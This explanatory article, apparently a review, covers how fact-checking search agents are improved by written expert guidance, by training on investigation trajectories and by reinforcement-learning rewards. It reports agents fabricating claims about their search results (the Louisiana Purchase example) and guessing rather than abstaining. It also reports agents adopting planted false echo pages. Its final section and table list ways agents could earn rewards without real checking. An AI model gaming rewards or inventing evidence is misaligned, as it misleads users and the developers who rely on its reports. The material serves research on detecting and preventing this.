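The easiest way to improve an agent's checking is to write down how experts check claims and let the agent consult the instructions while it works. Fact-checkers have already written many such instructions for their staff. AFP's *How we work*, from the French news agency, requires at least two independent sources for the central claim of a fact-check. AFP's journalists look for the original study behind a statistic and a recording or official transcript behind a quote, and they can't rely on an AI-detection result alone.

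Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite this document and AFP's stylebook as a skill, a folder of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. The skill includes only the procedures for finding evidence and reaching a verdict. Its main file explains how to use the skill, and ten reference files cover subjects such as splitting up a claim, writing queries, judging sources and deciding when to stop searching.

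Their system, SkillCheck, adds the skill to the fact-checking agent DEFAME. At each step:

1. The agent reads the main file and a list of the reference files.
2. It picks the files that suit the claim and the current stage, or none.
3. The software adds the text of those files to the prompt.
4. The agent writes its next searches, or its verdict, with that text in front of it.

One claim was that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the US. Without the skill, the agent searched once, found general encouragement to get vaccinated and a mandate for soldiers, and called the evidence conflicting. With the skill, it also searched for Trump's statements and for an executive order. It learned that state and local governments are mainly responsible for public health, and correctly answered "refuted".

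Some of AFP's methods, such as asking local people for photos, can't be written into a skill for a search agent. In 2024, AFP checked a video that supposedly showed French armoured vehicles in Odesa. An election poster in the video pointed to a town in Poland, which a search agent might also have found. AFP's Warsaw office then contacted people in the town, who supplied a photo of the exact spot.

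### What the skill achieved

Chen and colleagues tested SkillCheck on 491 claims from AVeriTeC, using a fixed collection of pages. The last column of the table shows the change in F1 averaged over the four verdicts, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones.

| Model | Accuracy without the skill | Accuracy with it | Gain in points | Gain in average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 6.3 |
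| GPT-4o-mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 4.8 | 5.6 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 2.2 (not significant) | 4.0 (not significant) |

These gains amount to 11 to 24 claims. The accuracy gains are statistically significant for three of the four models, but the F1 gain is significant only for GPT-4o. There is therefore only weak evidence that the skill helps with the rarer verdicts, including "not enough evidence".

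GPT-4o-mini with the skill beat GPT-4o without it by 3.4 points and cost 61% less per claim. Most of this saving comes from the cheaper model: without the skill, GPT-4o-mini cost 94% less than GPT-4o and scored only 1.4 points lower. Adding the skill to the same model raised the cost about sixfold, from 1.1 to 7.0 cents per claim for GPT-4o, because the agent had to process about nine times as much text. These costs exclude searching.

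The skill also helped when Chen and colleagues tested it on the open web with 199 dated claims from ClaimReview2024+. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points for GPT-4o, 7.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 6.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. With so few claims, each system's accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain is probably real, though, because all three models improved and comparing two systems on the same claims is more precise than measuring either one alone.

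Most of the gain comes from better searching. When the agent could use the skill only while gathering evidence, accuracy rose by 3.0 points for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Using it for the verdict as well added another 1.0 points for GPT-4o and 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues did not test the skill at the verdict stage alone, so it might help more there than these additions suggest.

Giving the agent AFP's original documents raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues suggest that the originals mix broad principles with procedures meant for people, while the skill gives the agent direct instructions. For example, it includes search patterns for finding official transcripts. But Opus, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, wrote the skill. Nobody tested a skill that Opus wrote without AFP's documents, so it is unclear how much of the skill's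 gain comes from AFP's expertise.

The test also scored only verdicts. It doesn't show how often the agent reached a primary source, or whether the skill's advice on independent sources would protect it from planted documents. In *DRNoise*, a general instruction to confirm the answer helped little, while instructions that described the trap helped a lot. AFP's advice is somewhere between these two kinds of instruction.

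### When an agent has the guidance but misapplies it

A model can know how to do a check and still not do it during a larger task. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest and backed its estimate with an impossible statistic. It reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from data on 2,400 customers, when about 3.5 points would be normal.

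All six models identified this flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. In the chat, the impossible statistics influenced their estimates almost as much as valid ones did. Pradhan and Goley scored this influence from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows the source that disagrees.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to run. For Claude Opus 4.5, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, but the influence of valid ones also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism. That seems too harsh for the stronger models, since for GPT-5.4 the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. But the checklist barely changed the influence of impossible statistics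 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it increased their influence on two open-weight models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1.

Skills for other kinds of work show similar variation. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested expert-written skills on 87 tasks in areas such as science, finance and software. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, but the gain ranged from 4 to 26 points depending on the model and the software that ran it. When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skill, partly because the skills contained confidently stated mistakes.

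*SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that almost all evidence about skills comes from tests in which someone had already picked the right skill for the task. SkillCheck is an example, since its agent has one skill and only checks facts. A general assistant would first have to recognise that a user's question contains a claim worth checking.

### Writing guidance from labelled examples

Developers can also produce guidance without an expert's manual. In *Verification-Notebook Learning for Source-Aware Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Tan, 2026), a model judges picture-caption pairs from *MMFakeBench* while consulting a notebook that another copy of the model maintains. The second copy compares the verdicts and reasoning with the correct labels and adds general rules to the notebook. The software keeps the version of the notebook that scores best on separate examples. The model's weights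 never change, and a person can read and correct every rule.

In one example, a caption claimed that the comic-book character Black Canary is real. The model identified the character as fictional but labelled the picture and caption as mismatched. It should have labelled the text as false, so the lesson was to check the caption's facts before comparing it with the picture.

That rule improves the score, but it mostly teaches the model which label to choose, since it could already identify the character as fictional. Tan raised the average F1 from 45.2 to 63.4 with clearer instructions and label definitions, before using any notebook. A developer who tests written guidance should therefore compare it with a prompt that explains the labels equally well, to avoid mistaking a better understanding of the labels for better checking.

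*Co-FactChecker* (2026) describes a more labor-intensive alternative, in which an expert edits the model's reasoning as it checks each claim. People who evaluated this method preferred it to correcting the model through conversation.

### Learning from complete investigations

Training on worked examples puts the procedure into the model's weights, so the agent no longer has to read it for every claim. EviScene, an agent that Wang and colleagues built to check pictures, shows how this works and how hard the results can be to interpret.

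EviLens, a benchmark created by Wang and colleagues, gives an agent a picture without a caption. The agent has to work out what situation the picture shows, investigate it and answer "supported" or "refuted" with an explanation. The benchmark has 10,174 pictures, 3,114 supported and 7,060 refuted. Wang and colleagues made about four-fifths of them with image generators and took the rest from the web. Some of the generated pictures show documented situations, while others change a detail or invent an event. Two experts reviewed every picture and its evidence, and a third settled disagreements.

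EviLens counts an AI-made picture as supported if the picture shows something that really happened. It therefore tests whether the event happened, and an agent trained on it may answer "supported" for a fake photograph of a real event.

EviScene has three groups of tools. The first examines the picture, for instance by reading its text or enlarging a region. The second searches for web pages and similar pictures. The third opens pages and compares the picture with others. The agent can take up to 24 actions, and the software blocks fact-checking sites.

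The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning:

1. A large model, Qwen3.5-397B, acts as the teacher. It investigates each training picture with the same tools, in up to three attempts.
2. A reviewing model that knows the right answer checks whether the teacher reached it and whether the evidence in the record supports it. It also looks for bad habits, such as repeating a failed step.
3. The developers keep the first attempt that passes. This produced 4,872 trajectories from 8,647 training pictures.
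4. They train a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make the recorded steps more probable.

This training gives each token, a small piece of text, a weight of 2 in tool calls and the final report and a weight of 1 in the reasoning. An error in a search query therefore counts twice as much as an error in the reasoning that led to it.

### Learning from its own mistakes

A model trained only on a teacher's investigations may not know what to do after a mistake that the teacher would not have made. In the second stage, the smaller model learns from its own investigations:

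1. The developers freeze a copy of the model and let it investigate training pictures.
2. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, looks for the earliest bad decision that could have been put right, such as misreading a source.
3. Gemini writes a short hint about what to check. The hint must not reveal the verdict or supply the exact search.
4. The frozen copy receives the hint at that point and finishes the investigation.
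5. Gemini reviews the result. The developers keep it only if the decision improved, the verdict is right and the evidence supports it.
6. They train the model to choose, without the hint, what the frozen copy chose with it. They also include good decisions from successful investigations, so that the model does not lose them.
7. The updated model investigates again, and the process repeats.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* explains the idea behind this method, called on-policy self-distillation: the teacher is no stronger than the student, only better informed. At each token, training minimises

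−Σ *q* log *p*

where *q* is the probability that the frozen copy gives each possible token with the hint, and *p* is the model's probability without it. Suppose there are only two options, opening an exhibition schedule or searching for similar pictures. With the hint, the copy gives them 70% and 30%. If the model gives them 20% and 80%, the loss is about 1.19. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the model also reaches 70% and 30%. The model then has the habit without needing the hint.

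The main known danger is collapse, in which the model reasons in fewer and fewer ways. An agent that always investigates the same way could fail on unusual pictures even if it does well on familiar ones.

### Did EviScene learn to check?

The test set contains 377 supported and 1,150 refuted pictures. Balanced accuracy is the average of an agent's accuracy on each group. The last column counts an answer only if the verdict is right and the explanation gives enough evidence for it.

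| Agent | Supported pictures right | Refuted pictures right | Balanced accuracy | Right with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 79.6% | 72.2% | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 83.8% | 72.4% | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B with tools (the teacher) | 50.7% | 92.8% | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no tools | 79.1% | 52.4% | 65.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with tools | 51.2% | 93.5% | 72.3% | 42.9% |
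| The same after the first stage | 76.4% | 81.2% | 78.8% | 50.5% |
| The same after both stages | 80.1% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 52.3% |

With tools, GPT-5.5 gave only 19 more correct verdicts on the 1,527 pictures, but the number of correct verdicts with sufficient evidence rose by about 715. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed almost all of this change. Without tools, the model's correct verdicts were usually based on what it already knew or what looked plausible. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in evidence, because the prompt without tools asked only for a reason.

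Training the 9B model raised its balanced accuracy by 6.7 points but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 83.0% to 78.5%. The model got 109 more supported pictures right and 178 more refuted pictures wrong, so a large part of what it learned may be to answer "supported" more often.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate this from better judgement. Suppose the agent forms an impression of how well supported each picture is, and answers "supported" when the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions of supported and refuted pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

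*d*′ = *z*(share of supported pictures accepted) − *z*(share of refuted pictures accepted)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Lowering the threshold raises both shares without changing *d*′, which increases only with better judgement.

- Before training: *z*(0.512) − *z*(0.065) ≈ 0.03 + 1.51 = 1.54
- After training: *z*(0.801) − *z*(0.220) ≈ 0.85 + 0.77 = 1.62

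This difference could easily be due to chance, because there are only 377 supported pictures. Under the same assumptions, the untrained agent could have reached a balanced accuracy of about 78.0% just by moving its threshold, which would account for 5.6 of the 6.7 points gained. The bell curves are only an approximation, but they make it hard to attribute most of the gain to better judgement about which pictures are true.

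The new threshold is still useful. The untrained agent rejected almost half of the supported pictures, so its "refuted" verdicts were weak evidence against a claim. Tools had made this worse, since the same model without tools accepted 79% of them. The agent probably took an empty search as evidence that the event never happened. The teacher had the same bias, and the smaller model probably lost it because the developers kept only investigations with the right verdict. That filter can teach a model how often to say "supported" even if its searches don't improve.

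The evidence column gives better reason to think that the agent learned to check. Before training, 52% of its right verdicts came with sufficient evidence, and afterwards 67% did. About 143 more pictures got a right verdict with sufficient evidence. Even if these included all 109 of the additional right verdicts on supported pictures, a changed threshold would not explain the other 34. The true number it doesn't explain could be much higher, because Wang and colleagues don't report this measure separately for supported and refuted pictures.

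The trained agent's answers also depend on its searches. When Wang and colleagues switched off web search, balanced accuracy fell from 79.1% to 74.4%, and the rate of correct verdicts with sufficient evidence fell from 52.3% to 35.9%. These drops would have been much smaller if the agent had only imitated checking.

The second stage raised balanced accuracy by only 0.2 points and the evidence measure by 1.8 points, or about 27 pictures. Even this gain is doubtful, because the model was trained to produce investigations that Gemini 3.7 Flash would approve, and Gemini also graded the final answers. No human separately checked the grades.

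### Does the training carry over to new claims?

EviLens offers a limited test of transfer. All the generated training pictures came from one image generator, but the agent also improved on pictures from two others. On web pictures, balanced accuracy rose 3.9 points, from 73.3% to 77.2%, compared with a gain of nearly nine points on generated pictures. Because the web test set has almost equal numbers of supported and refuted examples, the 3.9-point gain amounts to about 11 more correct answers on 289 pictures.

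*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more directly with written claims. A mid-sized model investigated each claim. GPT-5.1, which was not given the correct verdict, reviewed every step after the first and either kept or revised it before the software carried it out. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on 4,361 trajectories that reached the correct verdict and used more than three tool calls.

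Average accuracy on six datasets rose from 50.6% to 57.7%. Three of the datasets had supplied no training claims:

| Dataset | Untrained, no search | Untrained with search | Trained with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimPlus (recent claims on many subjects) | 33.8% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 43.9% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| HealthFC (health) | 40.5% | 30.0% | 40.4% |

On the climate and health claims, the trained agent with search did no better than the untrained model without search. Training seems to have undone the harm caused by searching, and the agent gained much from search only on ClaimPlus.

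Training on the corrected steps gave higher accuracy than training on the mid-sized model's uncorrected trajectories, by 0.4 to 5.9 points in single runs on four datasets. The total number of tool calls hardly changed, but the agent trained on corrected steps searched more and opened 2.7 pages per claim instead of 4.8. That may be more efficient, but an agent that opens fewer pages also has fewer chances to notice that a search extract left something out.

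### Choosing between guidance and training

Written guidance needs no training, but the developer pays for the extra text with every claim. The skill adds about $59 per 1,000 claims for GPT-4o and less than $4 for GPT-4o-mini. Training costs a lot up front because a strong model has to produce and review thousands of investigations. Training makes more sense for an agent that will check a large number of claims, especially if it lets the developer use a small model. The trained 9B EviScene agent beat its 397B teacher on both balanced accuracy and evidence.

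**Dependence on the base model.** A developer can move a skill to a new model in minutes, although the gain may be different there. The model must also be able to apply the guidance, and the statistical checklist made two weaker models more trusting of false figures. Training can help a small model that would struggle to follow long instructions. But the result applies only to one set of weights, so the developer has to repeat the training to benefit from a better base model. Many commercial models can't be trained this way.

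AFP's procedures apply to many subjects, and the skill helped both with a fixed collection and on the open web. However, both tests used English claims from fact-checkers, and nobody has tried the skill on technical or private material. Training transfers less predictably than the skill, as the climate and health results show. A trained agent can also learn the proportions of its training set, such as how often a claim is true, and these may be wrong for the claims it checks later.

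A developer can start with a short skill and test it against a prompt that explains the verdicts equally well. If the trajectories show that the agent reads the right instructions but doesn't follow them, worked examples are the better remedy. Either way, the developer should report accuracy separately for true and false claims. Without that breakdown, EviScene's seven-point gain in balanced accuracy would look like better judgement, when most of it could come from a lower threshold for saying "supported".

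## Training agents with rewards

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, which may not include checking claims. Most developers give search agents a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give an example of the problem in *SOAR*. They asked Search-R1, an agent trained on whether its answers are right, where the Louisiana Purchase was signed in 1803. It retrieved three pages, none of which mentioned Paris, and then wrote that it knew from the search results that the answer was Paris. Because the answer is correct, the run would earn the full reward in training, and the false statement about the search results would become more likely.

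Rewarding only right answers also encourages an agent to stop early. Developers usually train on clean collections, where the first page that states an answer is nearly always right. If that page is right 95% of the time, an agent that stops there gets an average reward of 0.95 out of 1, and further searching can add at most 0.05. In these collections, the agent also never encounters a false claim that many pages have copied.

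The reward also encourages guessing. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting that the evidence is missing.

### How echoes mislead trained agents

Yang and colleagues measured both habits in November 2026, in the same work that retested the filter from *Evidence Laundering*. Their questions take at least two steps to answer. One question was when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Wikipedia's article on Flannery names William Randolph Hearst, and its article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. The researchers added eight short pages that stated 1890 without support. Search-R1 searched once for Flannery, got three of the false pages and answered 1890.

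The experiment used 1,114 such questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Agents could search up to four times and got three passages each time. Across five untrained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven agents that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, eight echoes overturned 58–73% of the answers that agents had got right on the clean collection. Size did not help. The 32-billion-parameter model adopted the false answer on 63% of these questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 61%. Search-R1, an agent trained from that smaller model, did so on 66%.

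Answer-only training also greatly reduced abstention. With the evidence deleted, the untrained 7B model abstained on 47% of questions. After 100 training steps, it abstained on 3–14%, depending on the run. The untrained model's higher rate did not show good judgement, however, because all the models tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact.

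Echoes mislead agents mainly by keeping them from retrieving the primary source. They fill the top search results, and the agent stops searching because it already has an answer. Yang and colleagues examined three agents, each on the questions it could answer without echoes. The agents retrieved the primary passage in 53–72% of runs with one echo and in 20–31% with eight. With eight echoes, they adopted the false answer in 25–34% of the runs where they retrieved the passage and in 70–85% of the runs where they didn't.

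Yang and colleagues conclude that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. This probably overstates their ability, because the questions on which an agent finds the source despite eight echoes may be easier. The researchers also forced Search-R1 to search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen. It then reached the primary passage in 29.5% of runs, about twice as often as before, but still adopted the false answer on 55.5% of questions.

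The agent's search queries matter as much as how often it searches. In one run, false pages named Tim Hanseroth as the writer of a Brandi Carlile song. Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", read that he does write songs for Carlile, and answered with his name. The correct answer was his twin brother, Phil Hanseroth. Queries like this one may be one reason forced searching helped less here than in *SafeSearch*.

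### Practising on altered collections

Yang and colleagues' training method, EchoSpec, gives the agent practice on five kinds of altered collection, as well as the original.

| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary passage | The original answer |
| Add pages that state a false answer without support | The original answer |
| Add the same pages, but with the true answer | The original answer |
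| Edit the primary passage so that it states a different answer | The new answer |
| Delete the passages that contain the evidence | Abstain |

The true and false echoes differ only in the answer, so an agent can't learn that short, unsupported pages or widely copied claims are always wrong. The match is imperfect, since a simple program that looks only at the words could pick out the false echo from a pair of one true and one false 60–68% of the time.

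Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the agent sometimes does already, and untrained agents rarely search past the echoes. EchoSpec therefore begins with a warm-start, meaning supervised fine-tuning on examples of the right behaviour:

1. A 32B model investigates the altered collections with a hint that lists the articles leading to the answer, such as Flannery's and then Hearst's.
2. The researchers keep a run only if it retrieved the primary passage and gave the right answer. If they had deleted the evidence, the run must include at least three searches before it abstains.
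3. They discard runs that mention the hint. They also discard runs that search for a hinted article before the question or a retrieved passage has named it. Otherwise the agent would learn to search for Hearst before it could know that he mattered.
4. They remove the hint, as in EviScene's training, and train the smaller model on the remaining 3,582 trajectories.

### When to answer and when to abstain

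After the warm-start, the agent practises with this reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, with the primary passage retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, without the primary passage | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −λ |

The penalty λ determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. Suppose it has retrieved the primary passage and its answer is right with probability *p*. Answering earns 1 with probability *p* and costs λ otherwise, so the average reward is

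*p* − λ(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0. The agent should therefore answer only if

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the threshold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. With λ = 1, it is 50%. Answer-only training corresponds to λ = 0, where any guess is worth making. A developer who wants an agent to answer only when it is 90% sure needs λ = 9.

The 9% threshold, which would be far too low for a fact-checker, applies only when the agent has the primary passage. Without it, a right answer earns 0.25, and the threshold rises to 0.1 / (0.25 + 0.1), or about 29%. The 29% threshold assumes the evidence exists. If the agent assigns probability *u* to the evidence being missing, abstaining earns *u* on average, and the agent should answer only if *p* > (0.1 + *u*) / 0.35. With *u* = 0.1, the threshold is 57%.

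These thresholds describe the best behaviour under the reward, but training may not produce it, and the agent may not estimate *p* well. When the researchers trained without the warm-start and raised λ from 0 to 0.2, the abstention rate when evidence had been deleted rose from 31% to 45%, while accuracy on the original collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

A common version of reinforcement learning subtracts a group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. On many questions, this division would remove the effect of λ. Suppose the evidence is available, but an agent abstains in two of eight attempts and answers wrongly in the other six. Each abstention earns 0 and each wrong answer −λ, so the average reward is −0.75λ. Each abstention is therefore 0.75λ above the average and each wrong answer 0.25λ below it. The standard deviation is about 0.43λ. Dividing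 by it cancels λ, so each abstention gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. With the division, agents abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps, so EchoSpec leaves it out.

EchoSpec also gives a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the primary passage and up to 0.15 for the articles that lead to it. The agent gets this bonus whatever it answers, so the thresholds don't change.

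### What EchoSpec achieved

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with eight false echoes, except for the last column. TrustRAG is the clustering filter described earlier.

| Agent | Adopted the false answer | Evidence reach | Accuracy | Abstained when evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Answer-only training | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec reward without the warm-start | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
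| Warm-start only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 36.5% |

EchoSpec halved conditional deference and tripled accuracy. It worked about as well with two search engines the agent had not used in training. It also reduced deference on Llama-3.1-8B from 70.0% to 30.6%.

The trained agent still investigates poorly. It found the primary passage in only about a quarter of runs, and the false echoes reduced its accuracy from 27% to 17%. It also still takes answers from echoes, since its accuracy rose to 44% with eight true ones. An agent that relied only on the primary source would have been equally accurate with true and false echoes.

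It isn't very selective about when it abstains either. It abstained on 38% of questions when the evidence was deleted and 28% when it was intact, a ten-point gap that is no larger than that of the best untrained models. The Llama version was much more selective, abstaining on 53% and 25%.

The 29% deference rate also combines two test sets with very different results. Deference was 19% when the language model that wrote the training echoes also wrote the test echoes, and 39% when a different model wrote them. Both tests use the same kinds of alteration as the training, so they don't show how the agent would handle a false page with invented evidence. The agent sees no information about who published a passage and searches only Wikipedia, so it can't learn to investigate a source.

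On seven ordinary question sets, 47% of its answers were right, compared with 38% for Search-R1. Because it sometimes abstained, it answered only 35% of all questions correctly, while Search-R1 answered 38% correctly.

Removing one part of the method at a time shows what produced these results:

- The warm-start and the reinforcement learning both matter a lot. Without the first, the agent adopted the false answer on 69% of questions, and without the second on 47%.
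- The larger teacher matters too. When the 7B model produced its own examples with the same kind of hints, deference was 51.5%.
- The penalty for wrong answers affects abstention. With λ = 0, deference stayed at 29%, but abstention with deleted evidence fell from 38% to 21%.
- The lower reward for unsupported answers and the bonus for retrieving evidence made little difference to deference. Removing either changed it by less than the variation between training runs.

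Resistance to echoes therefore seems to come mostly from good examples followed by practice on altered collections, and less from the details of the reward.

### Rewarding the steps of an investigation

EchoSpec needs questions whose primary source the developers already know. Fact-checking datasets sometimes contain a record of how people investigated each claim, and developers can reward an agent for following that record. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an early example, used rewards to shape how an agent plans, retrieves evidence and reasons about claims.

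Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, describe ProFact, an agent they trained on AVeriTeC. It writes questions whose answers would settle the claim, searches for those answers and gives a verdict. It earns a reward at each stage, for questions that resemble the annotators', for question-and-answer pairs that resemble theirs, and for the right verdict.

With Qwen2.5-7B, ProFact got 70.2% of 500 verdicts right, compared with 62.8% for the same agent trained only on verdicts. The gain ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points across four models. The Qwen2.5-7B agent trained only on verdicts did little better than always answering "refuted", which would score about 61%.

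ProFact's gain was larger, from 31.0% to 48.0%, when the evidence also had to match the annotators' evidence. That gain is less convincing because ProFact's reward and the benchmark's evidence score both use METEOR, a measure of word overlap. The benchmark requires a score of at least 0.25, and ProFact's training raised the average from 0.257 to 0.304. A small improvement in matching the annotators' wording could therefore bring many claims up to that threshold.

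In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested where such a reward should go. They trained agents on 14,000 questions for which they knew which passages were needed. One version added a bonus to the whole run based on how many of these passages the agent found. Another credited only the query that found each passage. Across seven question sets, the average score for word overlap with the right answer was 51.3 for answer-only training, 52.6 with the bonus for the whole run and 54.3 with credit for the query. When the researchers shuffled the credit among queries, the score fell to 52.2.

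After training, the agent found evidence for 32.0% of the necessary steps on 1,200 separate questions, up from 27.5%. But it did not get better at using evidence, since its answers were not consistently better than the earlier agent's when both had found equal amounts.

Annotators' records are expensive, so Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, use the question itself. Their reward, CaRR, starts with a language model that breaks a complex question into single facts. For the question about Flannery, one fact would be that he was an architect for an unnamed person, and another that this person entered publishing in a certain year. A fact counts if it passes three checks:

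1. The final answer names the people or things that the fact is about.
2. The pages that the agent cites support the fact.
3. Other supported facts connect it to the answer.

A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3 more, depending on how many facts it supports compared with the best attempt at the same question. For example, a right answer that supports half as many facts as the best attempt earns 0.85.

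On four benchmarks of difficult searches, CaRR beat answer-only training by an average of 8.0 points for a 4B model and 6.0 for a 30B model. In this test, the agents could process twice as much text as in training. On one of the benchmarks, BrowseComp, the 30B model scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after answer-only training, and 24.8% after training with CaRR. Case studies suggest that the answer-only agent did worse because it had learned to use only the last few clues in a question.

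CaRR doesn't check whether the cited pages are reliable, so it could train an agent to document its answers thoroughly with unreliable ones.

### Rewarding an agent for admitting what it doesn't have

SOAR is meant to prevent the invented evidence in the Louisiana Purchase example. For every search query, the model also writes down what it remembers, without seeing its earlier reasoning. The agent gets this recalled information, labelled "internal", and the search results, labelled "external". Before it answers, it must declare which source it is using. It earns a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.2 for the correct format and 0.1 if its answer matches the source it declared.

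Huang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each agent's reasoning relied on the information it had been given. The rate of fabricated evidence was 16.1% for Search-R1 and 4.1% for SOAR. Most of the drop came from the separate lists, since the rate was already 6.8% without the reward for matching. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 37.2% to 41.4%.

The comparison probably makes SOAR look better than it is. The judge checked the reasoning against the block of information in the record, and in SOAR's format that block includes the model's own memories. A false memory could therefore count as a valid basis for an answer. Huang and colleagues also replaced the evidence for 5% of the training questions with misleading information, and SOAR's accuracy fell by 1.9 points and Search-R1's by 3.9. They left deliberate misinformation to future work.

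Other researchers reward abstention directly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, first tried a fixed reward for every abstention. With a reward of 0.05 and no warm-start, the agent refused 99.9% of questions, although in theory it should have answered whenever it was more than 5% sure. Dividing by the standard deviation probably caused this, because in a group of failed attempts it gives even the smallest reward for abstaining as much influence as a large one.

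Their method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for each question. The researchers first measure how often the model answers the question correctly, *p*, and then give an abstention a reward of

1 − *p*<sup>γ</sup>

The "courage" factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes abstaining less attractive. With γ = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is about 0.21 on a question the model gets right 30% of the time, and 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. The training software also lowers the reward when the agent abstains more than expected and raises it when the agent abstains less.

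After a warm start, AWA-RL reduced wrong answers from 44% to 28% of questions, while right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 produced about as many wrong answers as AWA-RL but fewer right answers, 48.8%.

AWA-RL teaches an agent which questions it tends to get wrong, which is different from teaching it to notice missing evidence. When Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence in their tests, the released AWA-RL agent never abstained. The limit of four searches was part of the reason, since 60% of its runs on one test set ended with a request for a fifth. But it still abstained on less than 1% of questions when allowed eight searches. It also rarely abstained on ordinary questions in these tests, so the prompt or the released version may differ from those Zhang and colleagues used for their own results.

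### Earning the reward without checking

An agent can earn many of these rewards by using its tools in the required format and giving right answers, even if its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this "tool-call hacking" and tries to prevent it by giving each piece of evidence an identifier that the agent must cite in both its reasoning and its answer. This makes the evidence easier to trace, though an agent could still attach an identifier to a conclusion it had already reached.

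CaRR counts at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent can't game the reward by citing everything it finds. Without the check that facts connect to the answer, the agent learned to find people and things that fitted single facts but had nothing to do with the answer, and the 4B model's BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Rewarding supported facts even in wrong answers lowered accuracy to 13.3%, below the 14.1% the model had before reinforcement learning.

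An agent could exploit each of the rewards above in a different way. Researchers have not shown that agents use all of these exploits, but a developer can test for them.

| What earns the reward | How to earn it without checking | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers worded like the annotators' (ProFact) | Copy the annotators' usual phrasing | Score the evidence by its content instead of its wording |
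| Citations that support each fact (CaRR) | Choose an answer first, then look for pages to cite | Look for searches that already contain the answer |
| An answer that matches the declared source (SOAR) | Write the answer, then declare whichever list contains it | Remove the answer from that list and run the agent again |
| Abstaining on difficult questions (AWA-RL) | Abstain whenever a topic looks hard | Compare abstention with the evidence present and deleted |
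| Retrieving the primary passage (EchoSpec) | Retrieve it and then ignore it | Change the passage and see whether the answer changes |
| A reward after every search (*ToE*) | Look up a published verdict | Remove fact-checking sites from the results |

The last row refers to *ToE* (2026), in which an agent learns to choose among kinds of search. The agent can look for counter-evidence, which is useful practice, but it can also query PolitiFact and Snopes.

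The most direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it. In the invented example of Tarn Ferries, a developer could change only the fine in the court order, from £40,000 to £55,000. An agent that opens the order and still answers £40,000 has not used it. EchoSpec's results include a test of this kind. When Yang and colleagues edited the primary passage, the agent gave the new answer on only about 15% of questions, although it had answered 27% correctly with the original passage. They attribute part of the problem to the agent abstaining when the edited passage contradicted what it remembered.

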